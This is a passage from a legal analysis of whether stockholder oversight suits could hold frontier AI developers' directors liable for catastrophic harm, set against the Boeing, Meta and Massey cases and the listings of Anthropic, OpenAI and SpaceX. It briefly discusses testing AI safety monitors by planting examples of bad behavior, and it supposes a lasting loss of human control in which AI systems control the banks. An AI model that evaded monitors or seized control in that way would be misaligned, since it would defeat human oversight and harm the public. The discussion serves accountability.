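A cynical director could read the door-plug ruling as advice to hold more meetings and take better notes, and lawyers' commentary gives that reading some support. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends that boards record how they engage with risks as they do so. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) calls a good-faith effort, "appropriately documented", a bulwark against liability. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm defended Boeing's directors, also stresses the value of detailed records. After the 2021 ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) said that, for litigation, documenting oversight is perhaps even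 more important than the oversight itself.

None of these lawyers suggests keeping minutes instead of improving safety, but Boeing's directors did not have to show that its aircraft had become safer. The stamping problem had not improved, and federal investigators traced the blowout to mistakes they called symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues". The directors won because they had paid attention and managers had been trying to fix the problems.

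Vague reports can protect directors better than precise ones. Boeing's board knew that the aviation regulator had sent formal notices, but the directors were safer because nobody could show that they knew what was in the notices. Managers at an AI developer could likewise tell the board that "some evaluations raised questions" without naming them. Delaware made vague reporting more tempting in March 2025, when it largely limited stockholders' inspection rights to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. Plaintiffs are now less likely to obtain an alarming email between engineers before the judge decides whether to dismiss the case.

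Still, a court probably has little to examine besides what directors asked, what they heard and what they did next, because a judge cannot tell whether a frontier model is safe and the developers' own scientists disagree about it. Records of those actions can also hurt directors, as the Regions case showed. A committee that meets nine times a year may do some good even if its members mainly want to avoid being sued, because managers have to prepare something to tell it.

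The objection is stronger for tail risks than for aircraft defects. Boeing could count stamping errors and pieces of debris, so its directors could see whether a plan was working. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes a committee has prevented, and its minutes might look excellent for years while the danger grew. But directors can ask for figures on how well the safeguards work. Boeing deliberately left debris in some aircraft to test whether inspectors would find it. An AI developer can similarly plant examples of bad behavior among its models' actions and count how many its monitors catch. A board that asked for that number, and held back a model when it was low, would have a much stronger defense than one with only minutes of a discussion about risk.

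## What loss can be recovered when the harm falls on outsiders?

Even a stockholder who proves that directors acted in bad faith will generally recover no damages unless the company itself lost something. In *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery case over the 737 MAX crashes, Vice Chancellor Zurn acknowledged that the people killed and their families were the primary victims. But she wrote that corporate law also recognizes "another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders", and the suit was about the harm to them. Quimbee's case summary, *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, puts Boeing's costs from the crashes at about $22.5 billion as of 2020. The $237.5 million settlement, which went to Boeing, equaled about 1 percent of those costs.

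Deaths affect the damages in a derivative suit only by costing the company money. Bubb and Cohen, who want Delaware to enforce public law more vigorously, still consider damages based on harm to society "neither available nor appropriate". One reason is that the laws companies break do not quantify the full harm.

### How outside harm reaches the company

Some of the costs come through the legal system, as damages to victims, fines, legal fees or the loss of a license. Others arise without any legal penalty. The law professor Roy Shapira, in *Mission Critical ESG and the Scope of Director Oversight Duties*, describes how a damaged reputation can make it harder for a company to hire good people, raise money and sell its products. Losing a few dozen leading researchers could cost a frontier developer more than most fines.

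A company's loss from harm to outsiders can depend on facts unrelated to its directors' conduct. Suppose a model helps terrorists kill 300 people in the United States. The victims' families sue, and the developer pays them $1 billion and loses another $2 billion of business as customers leave. If the same attack happened in a country whose courts could not reach the developer, and customers stayed, the developer might lose only some legal fees. It could then recover almost nothing from its directors, even though they had behaved just as badly.

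A fall in the share price is evidence of the company's loss, not an additional loss. If investors expect $10 billion in fines, the company's market value may drop by $10 billion, but adding the two together would count the same loss twice.

### A suit on behalf of the whole economy

An investor who owns shares in thousands of companies could lose far more from a catastrophe than the company that caused it would. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to hold directors responsible for that wider loss. His suit concerned social media, but his theory would have fit a global AI catastrophe even better.

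McRitchie started from the standard formula that directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders". He argued that stockholders are investors, and that prudent investors diversify. Institutions owned 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and the law requires many of them to diversify. The return on a diversified portfolio depends mainly on the whole market, which follows the economy over time. He concluded that directors should run a company in the way that is best for the economy, even if the company earns less.

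According to the complaint, Meta's directors had done the opposite. McRitchie cited press reports that Meta had kept pursuing young users after its own research found that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. In 2021 the company spent $44 billion buying back its own shares, compared with the $5 billion in safety spending that its board cited. He also framed the case as an oversight claim, alleging that Meta had no system for monitoring the damage it did to its stockholders' other investments and that its directors had ignored red flags in the press reports.

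In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the suit. He read "its stockholders" to mean people who own shares in that particular company, in their role as its investors. He acknowledged that no Delaware decision had stated this reading explicitly, though many depended on it.

One was the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on the 1985 takeover battle for Revlon, the cosmetics company. Revlon's directors had favored one bidder partly because it promised to support the value of notes the company had issued. Many noteholders were probably stockholders too, since they had recently received the notes in exchange for some of their shares. The court still found a breach of loyalty, because the directors' job by then was to get the best price for the shares. If directors could not favor stockholders' other investments in the same company, they could hardly have a duty to protect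 stockholders' investments elsewhere.

Merger cases also supported Laster's reading. When one public company buys another, a diversified investor may own shares in both, so she gains little from a higher price. Delaware judges nevertheless examine whether the seller's stockholders received enough. Courts were already focusing on a single company's money in 1832. In a case that year about directors who had raised capital to mine coal and then speculated in stocks, a New York judge wrote that directors who willfully misapply a company's funds must personally make good the loss.

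Laster thought McRitchie's strongest argument was about externalities, which are effects of an activity that the person doing it does not pay for. A factory that saves money by polluting keeps the savings, while its neighbors bear most of the harm. Laster called this "a serious concern" but considered corporate law the wrong way to address it. Legislatures can ban or tax the harm, and Delaware supports them by treating a knowing violation of the law as disloyal even when it is profitable. If Delaware demanded more, companies could incorporate in another state.

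He also cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who object that what is good for a diversified portfolio may be bad for the public. Someone who owns shares in every competitor in an industry may want them all to produce less and charge more. The objection is less troubling for frontier AI, where weaker competition might also lead to slower and more careful releases.

Judges have cited stockholders' diversification as a reason to let directors take risks, but after *McRitchie*, a stockholder cannot use it to argue that directors must avoid endangering everything else she owns.

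Under McRitchie's theory, too, deaths would have counted only if they lowered the value of investors' portfolios. A disaster that killed thousands of poor people in a country with few listed companies might barely have counted.

### What a charter could change

Laster pointed out that companies can already adopt McRitchie's rule through their charters, and he drafted sample wording for three ways to do so. A charter could limit the company's purpose to businesses that do not benefit the company at the economy's expense. It could restrict the directors' powers to promoting the welfare of diversified investors. Or it could state that directors owe their duties for the benefit of stockholders as diversified investors. Investors who like the rule can favor companies that adopt it.

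He compared the last of these to Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, the form that Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company use. But that form does not make outsiders' losses the company's own, so a stockholder seeking damages on Anthropic's behalf would presumably still have to show what Anthropic had lost.

Even without a special charter provision, directors may choose to protect outsiders. Laster rejected as a caricature the idea that they must ignore harm to the wider economy. He wrote that a company that becomes a "pariah" will not create lasting value for its stockholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* agrees that courts cannot compel a board to reduce outside harm, but argues that Laster's language put too much emphasis on the single company. Boards already accommodate diversified investors, for example by avoiding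 unrelated acquisitions that would make their own company safer but less efficient. On this view, the business judgment rule also protects a board that decides to avoid harming the wider economy, and stockholders who disagree can vote against the directors.

A frontier developer's board could therefore spend $1 billion on safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, and a stockholder who sued over the expense would probably lose. Courts would show the same deference to a board that lawfully refused to pay for the safeguards.

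### What can break the link

Victims can make a developer pay only if tort law gives them a claim, and it is still uncertain how courts will apply tort law to frontier AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that negligence law already gives some force to voluntary AI standards, because American courts ask which precautions were reasonable, not just which were customary. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat was at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. They also note that nuclear operators are responsible for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and suggest a similar principle for AI companies whose models criminals misuse.

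The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could also treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, if they became convinced of the danger. The developer would then have to pay for the resulting harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

Neither theory would cover every loss, because American courts usually deny compensation for purely financial losses to people who suffered no injury or property damage. If an AI system helped hackers shut down a power grid, thousands of shops might be unable to recover their lost sales from anyone.

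Problems with causation can also keep outsiders' harm from becoming a loss to the company. A developer might argue that the attackers could have used a rival's model, or one that anyone can download. Some harm may be too indirect to hold any company liable for it. LawAI, a research institute, thinks that if a lab's advances lead competitors to move faster and take less care, making that lab pay for harm from the resulting race would be neither appropriate nor feasible. The lab's stockholders would then have no damages bill to pass on to the directors, even if the race ended in disaster.

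Lawmakers can also limit what a company owes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiological damage from American nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Developers of military AI might already have some protection, because federal law can shield contractors that build equipment to the government's precise specifications. A cap on AI developers' liability would reduce the company's loss and therefore, perhaps without Congress intending it, the amount a stockholder could recover from directors who had acted in bad faith.

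Limited liability matters most in corporate groups. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. If victims could sue only the subsidiary that trained a model, the parent might lose its investment in that subsidiary but keep its other businesses. A derivative suit against the parent's directors would then seek to recover the lost investment, not everything the subsidiary owed.

### Do the profits count?

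A company may have profited from the misconduct before losing money because of it. Suppose managers skip legally required tests, with the board's knowledge, and launch a model three months early, which earns the company an extra $2 billion. The model then contributes to a disaster that costs the company $3 billion. If the aim is to compensate the company, the recoverable loss is the net $1 billion. If the early launch had earned $4 billion, there would be no net loss and perhaps nothing to recover.

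Bubb and Cohen accept this arithmetic for claims meant to protect stockholders' money but reject it for claims meant to make companies obey the law, because it would let directors pay less when a violation was more profitable. Under their proposal, directors would be liable for the full $3 billion in both versions. They do not propose taking away the profits as well, and the plaintiff would still have to show that the directors' breach caused the losses.

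They point out that Delaware judges do not always limit a remedy to compensation. A director who profits from disloyalty may have to hand over the gain even if the company lost nothing. They acknowledge that these cases do not settle how to measure damages here, but the cases weaken the claim that compensation must be the only aim. It would also be odd if directors who knowingly broke the law for profit could use that profit as a defense.

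The choice could matter a great deal in AI because being first to market may be very valuable. Under the net approach, the parties would also have to argue over which gains came from the violation. Skipping one set of tests might explain three months of sales, but it is unlikely to explain everything the model earned. The directors might claim that the early launch also won customers and investors who would otherwise have gone to a rival, and a court would have trouble valuing that benefit.

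### A ceiling on the company's loss

Now suppose a company has net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $300 billion, and the law makes it pay for half of any harm it causes. The other half falls outside tort law or is too hard to prove. This example ignores insurance and lost customers.

| Harm to outsiders | Company's legal share | What the company can lose | Part of the harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
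| $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 50% |
| $300 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion | 50% |
| $30 trillion | $15 trillion | $300 billion at most | 1% at most |

If each death counts as $10 million of harm, the three rows correspond to 300, 30,000 and 3 million deaths. The company's loss stops growing when the harm reaches $600 billion, because its half of the harm then equals everything it has. A $30 trillion catastrophe therefore costs the company no more than a $600 billion one, although it does fifty times as much damage.

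The real ceiling could be considerably lower. Much of a frontier developer's value lies in the profits investors expect it to earn, and those expectations would probably collapse after a catastrophe. A company worth $300 billion before the catastrophe might be worth very little by the time a court ordered it to pay.

The company in the last row would owe $15 trillion, and someone suing on its behalf might argue that this whole debt is its loss. A judge who agreed could enter an enormous judgment, but no director could pay it. Because the company would be insolvent, any money recovered from the directors would go largely to its creditors, including victims it had failed to pay. Outsiders could therefore receive a little from a derivative suit. A recovery of $300 million, more than Boeing's, would give creditors about two cents for every $1,000 of the $15 trillion they were owed.

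Ordinary tort suits have the same limit. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil distinguishes insurable risks, which damages can make a company take into account, from uninsurable ones, where the harm would be so large that victims could not enforce an award. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk through punitive damages when a smaller, related incident occurs.

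Under that proposal, a $3 billion incident that came close to being much worse could cost the company far more than $3 billion. The directors' possible liability would also rise if judges counted the punitive damages as part of the company's loss. But the proposal depends on a smaller incident happening first, and Weil accepts that some uninsurable risks may give no such warning.

### When nobody is left to sue or pay

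The corporate-loss requirement would be easy to meet after a civilization-scale event, since the company might have lost everything. But the suit would fail for practical reasons. Recovery would require someone to bring the claim, a court to decide it, officials to enforce the judgment, the company or someone entitled to its assets to receive the money, and a market in which to spend it. In an online comment, Weil describes harm as practically impossible to compensate if "no one is alive to sue or be sued", or if the legal system has stopped working.

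A legislature could change the rule that only the company's loss counts, for example by letting victims' families sue directors who had knowingly neglected safety. That could matter a great deal to the families of 300 people killed in an attack. But no rule about damages would make a difference after human extinction, because nobody would be left to enforce it. Tort claims, regulators' fines and insurance policies would be useless for the same reason.

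Lawsuits could continue after some civilization-scale events. After a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, Delaware's courts might reopen within a year or two, with the developer bankrupt and some of its directors still alive. A claim could then go ahead, and the main limit on recovery would be how little money was left. After a lasting loss of human control over AI, judges might still hear the case and rule against the directors but be unable to enforce the judgment if AI systems controlled the banks.

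## Who could bring the suit?

A stockholder can sue on a Delaware company's behalf only if she owned its stock when the wrong happened, or later inherited the stock from someone who owned it then. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that she must also keep the stock until the case ends. If she sells it, or a merger turns it into cash, she normally loses the right to continue.

Delaware sets no minimum number of shares a stockholder must own to bring a derivative suit. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Elon Musk's pay package, worth up to about $56 billion. He won in the Court of Chancery in 2024, but the Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.

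The timing rule complicates oversight claims because directors can neglect a risk for years before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer's board ignores safety testing from January 2026, the company releases a dangerous model in September, and the model causes a disaster in summer 2027. An investor who bought stock in November 2026 could sue over the neglect after her purchase but would have trouble suing over the release. An investor who had held stock since 2024 could sue over both the release and the later neglect.

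### Why victims, customers and option holders do not qualify

Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to self-harm and violence. A family that won such a case could collect from OpenAI but could not sue the directors on OpenAI's behalf. Customers are in the same position. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in California in November are suing under the state's business-practices laws, not as shareholders.

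The public benefit form does not change this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's directors must consider the people their companies affect, but Delaware allows only stockholders to enforce that duty. Under the timing rule, a victim who bought a share after the disaster could not sue over what came before.

Most employees with stock options do not qualify either. An option gives its holder the right to buy stock at a set price, but she owns no stock until she uses it. Restricted stock units are promises to deliver shares later, so their holders do not own the stock yet either. An engineer who holds only options or units cannot sue, even if they are worth millions of dollars and she knows which tests her managers skipped.

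### Why a private developer's stockholders rarely sue

Stockholders of private companies do sometimes bring oversight suits. The ice cream maker Blue Bell was privately held when Jack Marchand sued its directors, but dilution had just reduced the value of its stockholders' shares, and they did not need the company's goodwill. A private AI developer's stockholders are mostly founders, employees, investment funds and business partners, who may need that goodwill.

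Founders would often be among the directors being sued. Employees would be suing their bosses, and they can usually sell their private shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale. A venture fund that sued one company's directors might find other founders less willing to take its money. Business partners have even more to lose, because they may depend on the developer's models or sell it computing power.

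Anthropic's contracts from before its stock-market listing show how mixed these interests can be. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and that Amazon had agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power. An investor with that much influence can demand changes privately, and a public lawsuit could damage an investment worth far more than any recovery from the directors.

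Some stockholders have also waived their right to inspect company records. Startups' standard option agreements, which many companies file with regulators when they go public, often include a "Waiver of Statutory Information Rights" that lasts until the company lists its stock. An employee who signs can still sue, but a judge would be more likely to dismiss an oversight claim brought without those records. The number of OpenAI employees who have signed such a waiver is not public.

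Investors sometimes promise not to sue. In *New Enterprise Associates 14 v. Rich* (2023), venture funds had agreed not to challenge certain sales of Fugue, a cloud-security company, in a clause that followed a standard form from the venture-capital industry's trade association. Vice Chancellor Laster ruled that sophisticated investors can make such a promise, but that it cannot protect directors who intentionally harm the company. A similar promise would therefore probably not defeat an oversight claim, which requires bad faith, but it might discourage an investor who would have to spend a year arguing about the contract first.

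OpenAI put a different kind of pressure on former employees. Exit documents published by Vox in May 2024 let the company cancel their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. The agreements restricted criticism rather than derivative suits, but they show how much power a private company can have over the stockholders who know most about its failings.

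### OpenAI is still private

A plaintiff may be harder to find at OpenAI than at any other leading American developer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 percent, while employees and other investors held the rest. Later investments have presumably reduced those percentages.

In June 2026, OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidential paperwork for a listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a 2026 listing because of the work still needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), delaying it until at least 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

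If one of OpenAI's models caused a disaster before then, the foundation would be an unlikely plaintiff. It could replace the company's directors and have the new board sue, but the two boards have largely overlapped, so the foundation's directors might be suing themselves. Microsoft would probably be reluctant to sue too, because it has a large business built on OpenAI's models. The most plausible plaintiff is a former employee who owns actual stock, left on bad terms and no longer needs anything from the company.

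Stockholders suing to enforce OpenAI's public benefit duties, rather than bringing an ordinary oversight claim, would also have to meet an ownership threshold. Delaware lets stockholders in an unlisted benefit corporation sue over how directors balanced profit against the public interest only if they together hold at least 2 percent of its shares. At OpenAI's June valuation, that is about $17 billion of stock.

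### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic was in much the same position until November 2026, when it completed the public offering it had registered on October 26. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

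Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offered shares for individual investors, worth as much as $16 billion at the offer price. These investors mostly have no other connection to Anthropic, but any of them could bring an oversight claim over neglect that occurred after they bought. The listing also made the public benefit duty much easier to enforce, because Delaware lowers the required holding for listed companies from 2 percent of the company to $2 million of stock, if that is less. Anthropic's stockholders could meet this requirement with about 24,000 shares at the offer price, whereas 2 percent of the company would have cost them $30 billion.

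These investors will have little say in who runs the company. Anthropic described an unusual structure on the cover of its registration statement:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors.
- A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
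- Ordinary investors get one vote per share, and the business partners' shares mostly carry no vote.

Anthropic warned that voting stockholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But in Delaware, an investor with one non-voting share can bring a derivative suit on the same terms as an investor with a thousand voting shares. Founder control might even help her argue that asking the board to sue would be pointless, if she could show that most directors were too close to the founders to judge them impartially. She would have a harder time showing that about directors whom Anthropic's trust had chosen.

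The trust could also make a derivative suit unnecessary. If it concluded that directors had neglected catastrophic risk, it could replace the ones it elects, and the new majority could have Anthropic sue the old directors. The company would then not have to prove that its own board was biased. However, the trustees might be reluctant, since they would have chosen some of the defendants. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. There is also little experience to go on, since Fortune counts only three companies that have ever installed guardians with the power to override investors.

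As a Delaware company, Anthropic can require stockholders to bring claims about its internal affairs in Delaware's courts, but it cannot bar such claims from those courts altogether. Delaware's statute also has no provision letting companies require stockholders to own a minimum stake before bringing an oversight suit. To copy SpaceX's restrictions, Anthropic would probably have to reincorporate in another state.

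### SpaceX and the $53 billion plaintiff

SpaceX took over xAI's models in February 2026 and listed its stock in June. It had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 29, lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3 percent, for stockholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. The law also narrowed stockholders' inspection rights, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026).

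SpaceX adopted the full 3 percent ownership requirement. In its IPO, the company sold about 556 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion and valuing the company at about $1.77 trillion. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* calculates that a plaintiff would have needed roughly $53 billion of stock to qualify. That is about 70 percent of all the shares sold in the offering. Deminor funds investor lawsuits, so it has an interest in the subject, but the arithmetic is right.

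Three officials who run or oversee large public pension funds objected before the listing. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) wrote that only Musk was likely to meet the ownership threshold. That would leave the right to sue with the man who runs the company and can elect its whole board. Their claim is probably a little too strong, because Alphabet, which invested in SpaceX in 2015, reportedly still held about 6 percent at the end of 2025 and may have stayed above the threshold. But Alphabet competes with SpaceX in AI, and a judge might doubt that it was suing for SpaceX's benefit.

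Stockholders may also combine their holdings to meet the 3 percent requirement, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its registration statement. The pension funds behind the letter had combined assets of just over $1 trillion, so they would have needed to put about 5 percent of those assets into SpaceX to qualify. Index-fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock often hold more than 3 percent of large American companies, but they spread those shares across many funds and hardly ever bring derivative suits. A group would also have to keep meeting the requirement throughout the case, because the rule covers maintaining a suit as well as starting one.

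SpaceX's bylaws would require a group that managed this to sue in a specialist Texas business court, without the right to a jury. To win, the group would have to show that a director's breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Deliberately avoiding learning about a danger might count as intentional misconduct, but a Texas court could read that term more narrowly than Delaware courts read bad faith.

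The 3 percent rule may not last. The D&O Diary, a publication on directors' liability insurance, predicts that plaintiffs will challenge restrictions like SpaceX's and may argue that directors breached their duties by adopting them. SpaceX acknowledged that further challenges were possible but pointed out that a federal district court had already enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company.

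### Does a listing solve the problem?

| Developer | State | Listed? | Who controls the board | Stock needed for an oversight suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | Yes, since November 2026 | A trust elects most directors; the founders control the election of the rest | One share |
| OpenAI | Delaware | No | A nonprofit foundation | One share, but few outsiders own any |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Texas | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk | 3 percent |
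| Alphabet and Meta | Delaware | Yes | Founders, through shares with extra votes | One share |

Once a Delaware company's shares are publicly traded, the shortage of plaintiffs is mostly solved. Specialist law firms look for cases after a company's share price falls. They work for a share of any recovery, so a client with a few hundred dollars of stock risks little by suing. Pension funds hold more stock and often have a public mission. New York State's pension fund, which Thomas DiNapoli oversees, and a Colorado fund for police and firefighters led the 737 MAX suit against Boeing.

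Officials from both funds also signed a letter criticizing SpaceX's governance, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk*. A Danish pension fund banned itself from owning SpaceX stock. That may be a reasonable protest, but a fund that refuses to own the stock also gives up any chance of suing. Most large pension funds can't choose freely because they track stock indexes and have to buy whatever the indexes include.

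A listing does not give plaintiffs the evidence they need, because Delaware's 2025 limits on inspecting company records apply to listed companies too. The state's Supreme Court upheld the legislation in February 2026, as Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* notes. Under the timing rule, public investors who bought Anthropic stock in November mostly cannot sue over decisions the board made before then. Only earlier shareholders can, and they lose that right if they sell their shares.

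SpaceX has millions of potential plaintiffs, but almost none of them qualify to sue. If OpenAI lists its shares as a Delaware company, the shortage of eligible plaintiffs should mostly disappear. If it first moved to Texas and adopted the rule requiring plaintiffs to hold 3 percent of the company's stock, a plaintiff would need about $26 billion of stock at OpenAI's June valuation.

### When the company fails

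The claim against directors is an asset of the company, and in bankruptcy it can be used to pay the company's debts. A trustee, or an administrator appointed under a bankruptcy plan, can then bring the claim without owning stock or showing that asking the board to sue would be futile. SpaceX's 3 percent rule should not block such a suit either, since it restricts suits by shareholders. Trustees also control the company's files, including internal emails.

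Trustees have used these advantages in oversight cases. After World Health Alternatives, a medical-staffing company, collapsed in 2006, its trustee accused former directors and officers of failing to prevent false financial reports. A Delaware bankruptcy judge let oversight claims proceed in 2008, including one against the company's in-house lawyer. In 2025, a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss oversight claims that a plan administrator had brought against former leaders of Teligent, a bankrupt maker of generic drugs. Bongiorno and colleagues called that ruling rare. Neither decision settled whether the defendants were liable.

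Victims owed damages by the company would share in any recovery as creditors. Since 2007, the Delaware Supreme Court has allowed creditors of an insolvent company to bring derivative claims even before the company files for bankruptcy.

A survivable catastrophe might bankrupt a frontier developer sooner than its cash reserves would suggest. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, but about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If most of its customers left, it could run out of money even without a large damages bill. Bankruptcy might still not lead to a suit, because a company can release its claims against directors in a deal with its lenders, or a trustee may decide that the case would cost more than the directors could pay.

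### When someone else buys the company

A larger rival might also buy a damaged developer for its chips, researchers and models. If it pays cash for all the shares, it gains control of the claim against the old directors.

Massey Energy is a discouraging precedent because its stockholders lost their suit against the directors after the company was sold. An explosion at one of Massey's coal mines killed 29 people in April 2010, and stockholders sued the directors for knowingly tolerating safety violations. Another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources, then agreed to buy Massey. The stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop the merger because it would take away their claims. Leo Strine, then a judge on that court, thought they had a viable case against the directors but let the merger go ahead. In 2017 the court dismissed the suit because the stockholders no longer held Massey stock.

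A buyer could in principle sue the old directors, but merger agreements commonly require the buyer to protect them. The same people may also be on both sides of the deal. Musk led both companies when SpaceX bought xAI, so SpaceX had little reason to look for claims against xAI's former leaders.

### What attorneys general can do

A state attorney general does not need to own stock to sue, but usually cannot bring the company's own claim for damages. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. This drastic step would not make directors repay anything.

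Attorneys general have more power over OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. They can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI. After a disaster, they could press the foundation to replace the company's directors or, as a stockholder, to sue them. Private supporters have much less leverage. Musk, an early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found he had filed too late.

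No charity controls Anthropic or SpaceX, so attorneys general can't use their authority over charities to pursue those companies' directors. They could still seek penalties from either company if it broke a state AI law. Those penalties would add to the company's loss, but a stockholder or trustee would have to sue the directors to recover it.

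## Which AI incidents could realistically lead to a suit?

Stockholders have mostly sued directors over events that cost a solvent company money and left a written record. Walmart and AmerisourceBergen, for example, had paid large settlements and remained solvent, and their stockholders could cite written warnings. Suits by bankruptcy trustees are the exception, because they involve insolvent companies.

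If AI cases follow the same pattern, an incident that costs the developer a lot of money and leaves extensive records may well lead to a suit, even if it is otherwise unremarkable. Incidents that alarm people but cost the developer little will rarely lead to one.

### Five suits from 2026

Stockholders of four large technology companies brought five AI-related derivative suits in 2026, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. Four are about copyright, and two of those also include claims over recordings of people's voices. The fifth is about privacy.

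| Company | Federal court and filing date | Alleged wrong | Alleged loss to the company | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Northern California, April 24 | Training a model on pirated books | Two copyright class actions and a 25% fall in the share price | August: plaintiffs asked to combine this suit with a second one; Adobe wanted a different judge |
| Microsoft | Western Washington, June 30 | Training AI on unlicensed works, partly through OpenAI; misleading investors | "Substantial" damage, linked to copyright suits | July: plaintiff linked the case to an investors' class action |
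| Apple | Northern California, August 14 | Using pirated books, YouTube videos and voice recordings | Legal claims and $45 billion of share buybacks at inflated prices | August: complaint filed |
| Alphabet (privacy) | Northern California, September | Ignoring repeated privacy violations | Billions of dollars in fines and settlements | September: complaint filed |
| Alphabet (training data) | Northern California, November 11 | Using pirated works and voice recordings | Legal claims and $169.6 billion of buybacks at inflated prices | No response from Alphabet by November 29 |

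No judge appears to have decided whether any of these suits can proceed.

Adobe allegedly trained a small language model on a dataset that included hundreds of thousands of pirated books. In its *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), a union pension fund compares Adobe's share price of $354.66 just after the first copyright suit with $264.67 just after the second, eight weeks later. But investors were selling software shares generally in early 2026 for fear of competition from AI, so the copyright suits may explain little of the drop. Adobe's legal exposure may also shrink. A judge dismissed one copyright suit against it in August for failing to allege enough injury, according to *Adobe seeks to relate recently filed securities derivative suits* (2026), a post on the case-tracking blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

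The Microsoft suit has better evidence that directors knew of the risk. The *Shareholder Derivative Complaint for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2026) lists copyright suits against the company going back to September 2023. Stockholders had also put forward proposals that raised the copyright problem, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Microsoft's directors approved statements opposing them in 2024 and 2025. Directors who opposed a warning in writing can't easily claim they never received it. A stockholder proposal about catastrophic AI risk could later help show that directors knew of that risk, even if the proposal lost the vote.

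Apple is a California company, and California law protects directors less than Delaware law does. According to the Apple *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), a California charter cannot free directors from damages for recklessly disregarding a serious risk to the company, or for "an unexcused pattern of inattention that amounts to an abdication" of their duty. A plaintiff might therefore win damages from Apple's directors without proving the knowing neglect that Delaware requires. The rule would not help plaintiffs suing the directors of Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, which are incorporated in Delaware or Texas.

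### How solid are the alleged losses?

The largest sums in these suits are for share buybacks. A company that hides bad news may overpay for its own shares because their price doesn't yet reflect the news. Daily Journal's *Apple investor sues board over alleged AI piracy, stock buybacks* (2026) puts Apple's disputed purchases at $45 billion. Rijo's *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $169.6 billion on 1.147 billion shares between April 2023 and November 2025.

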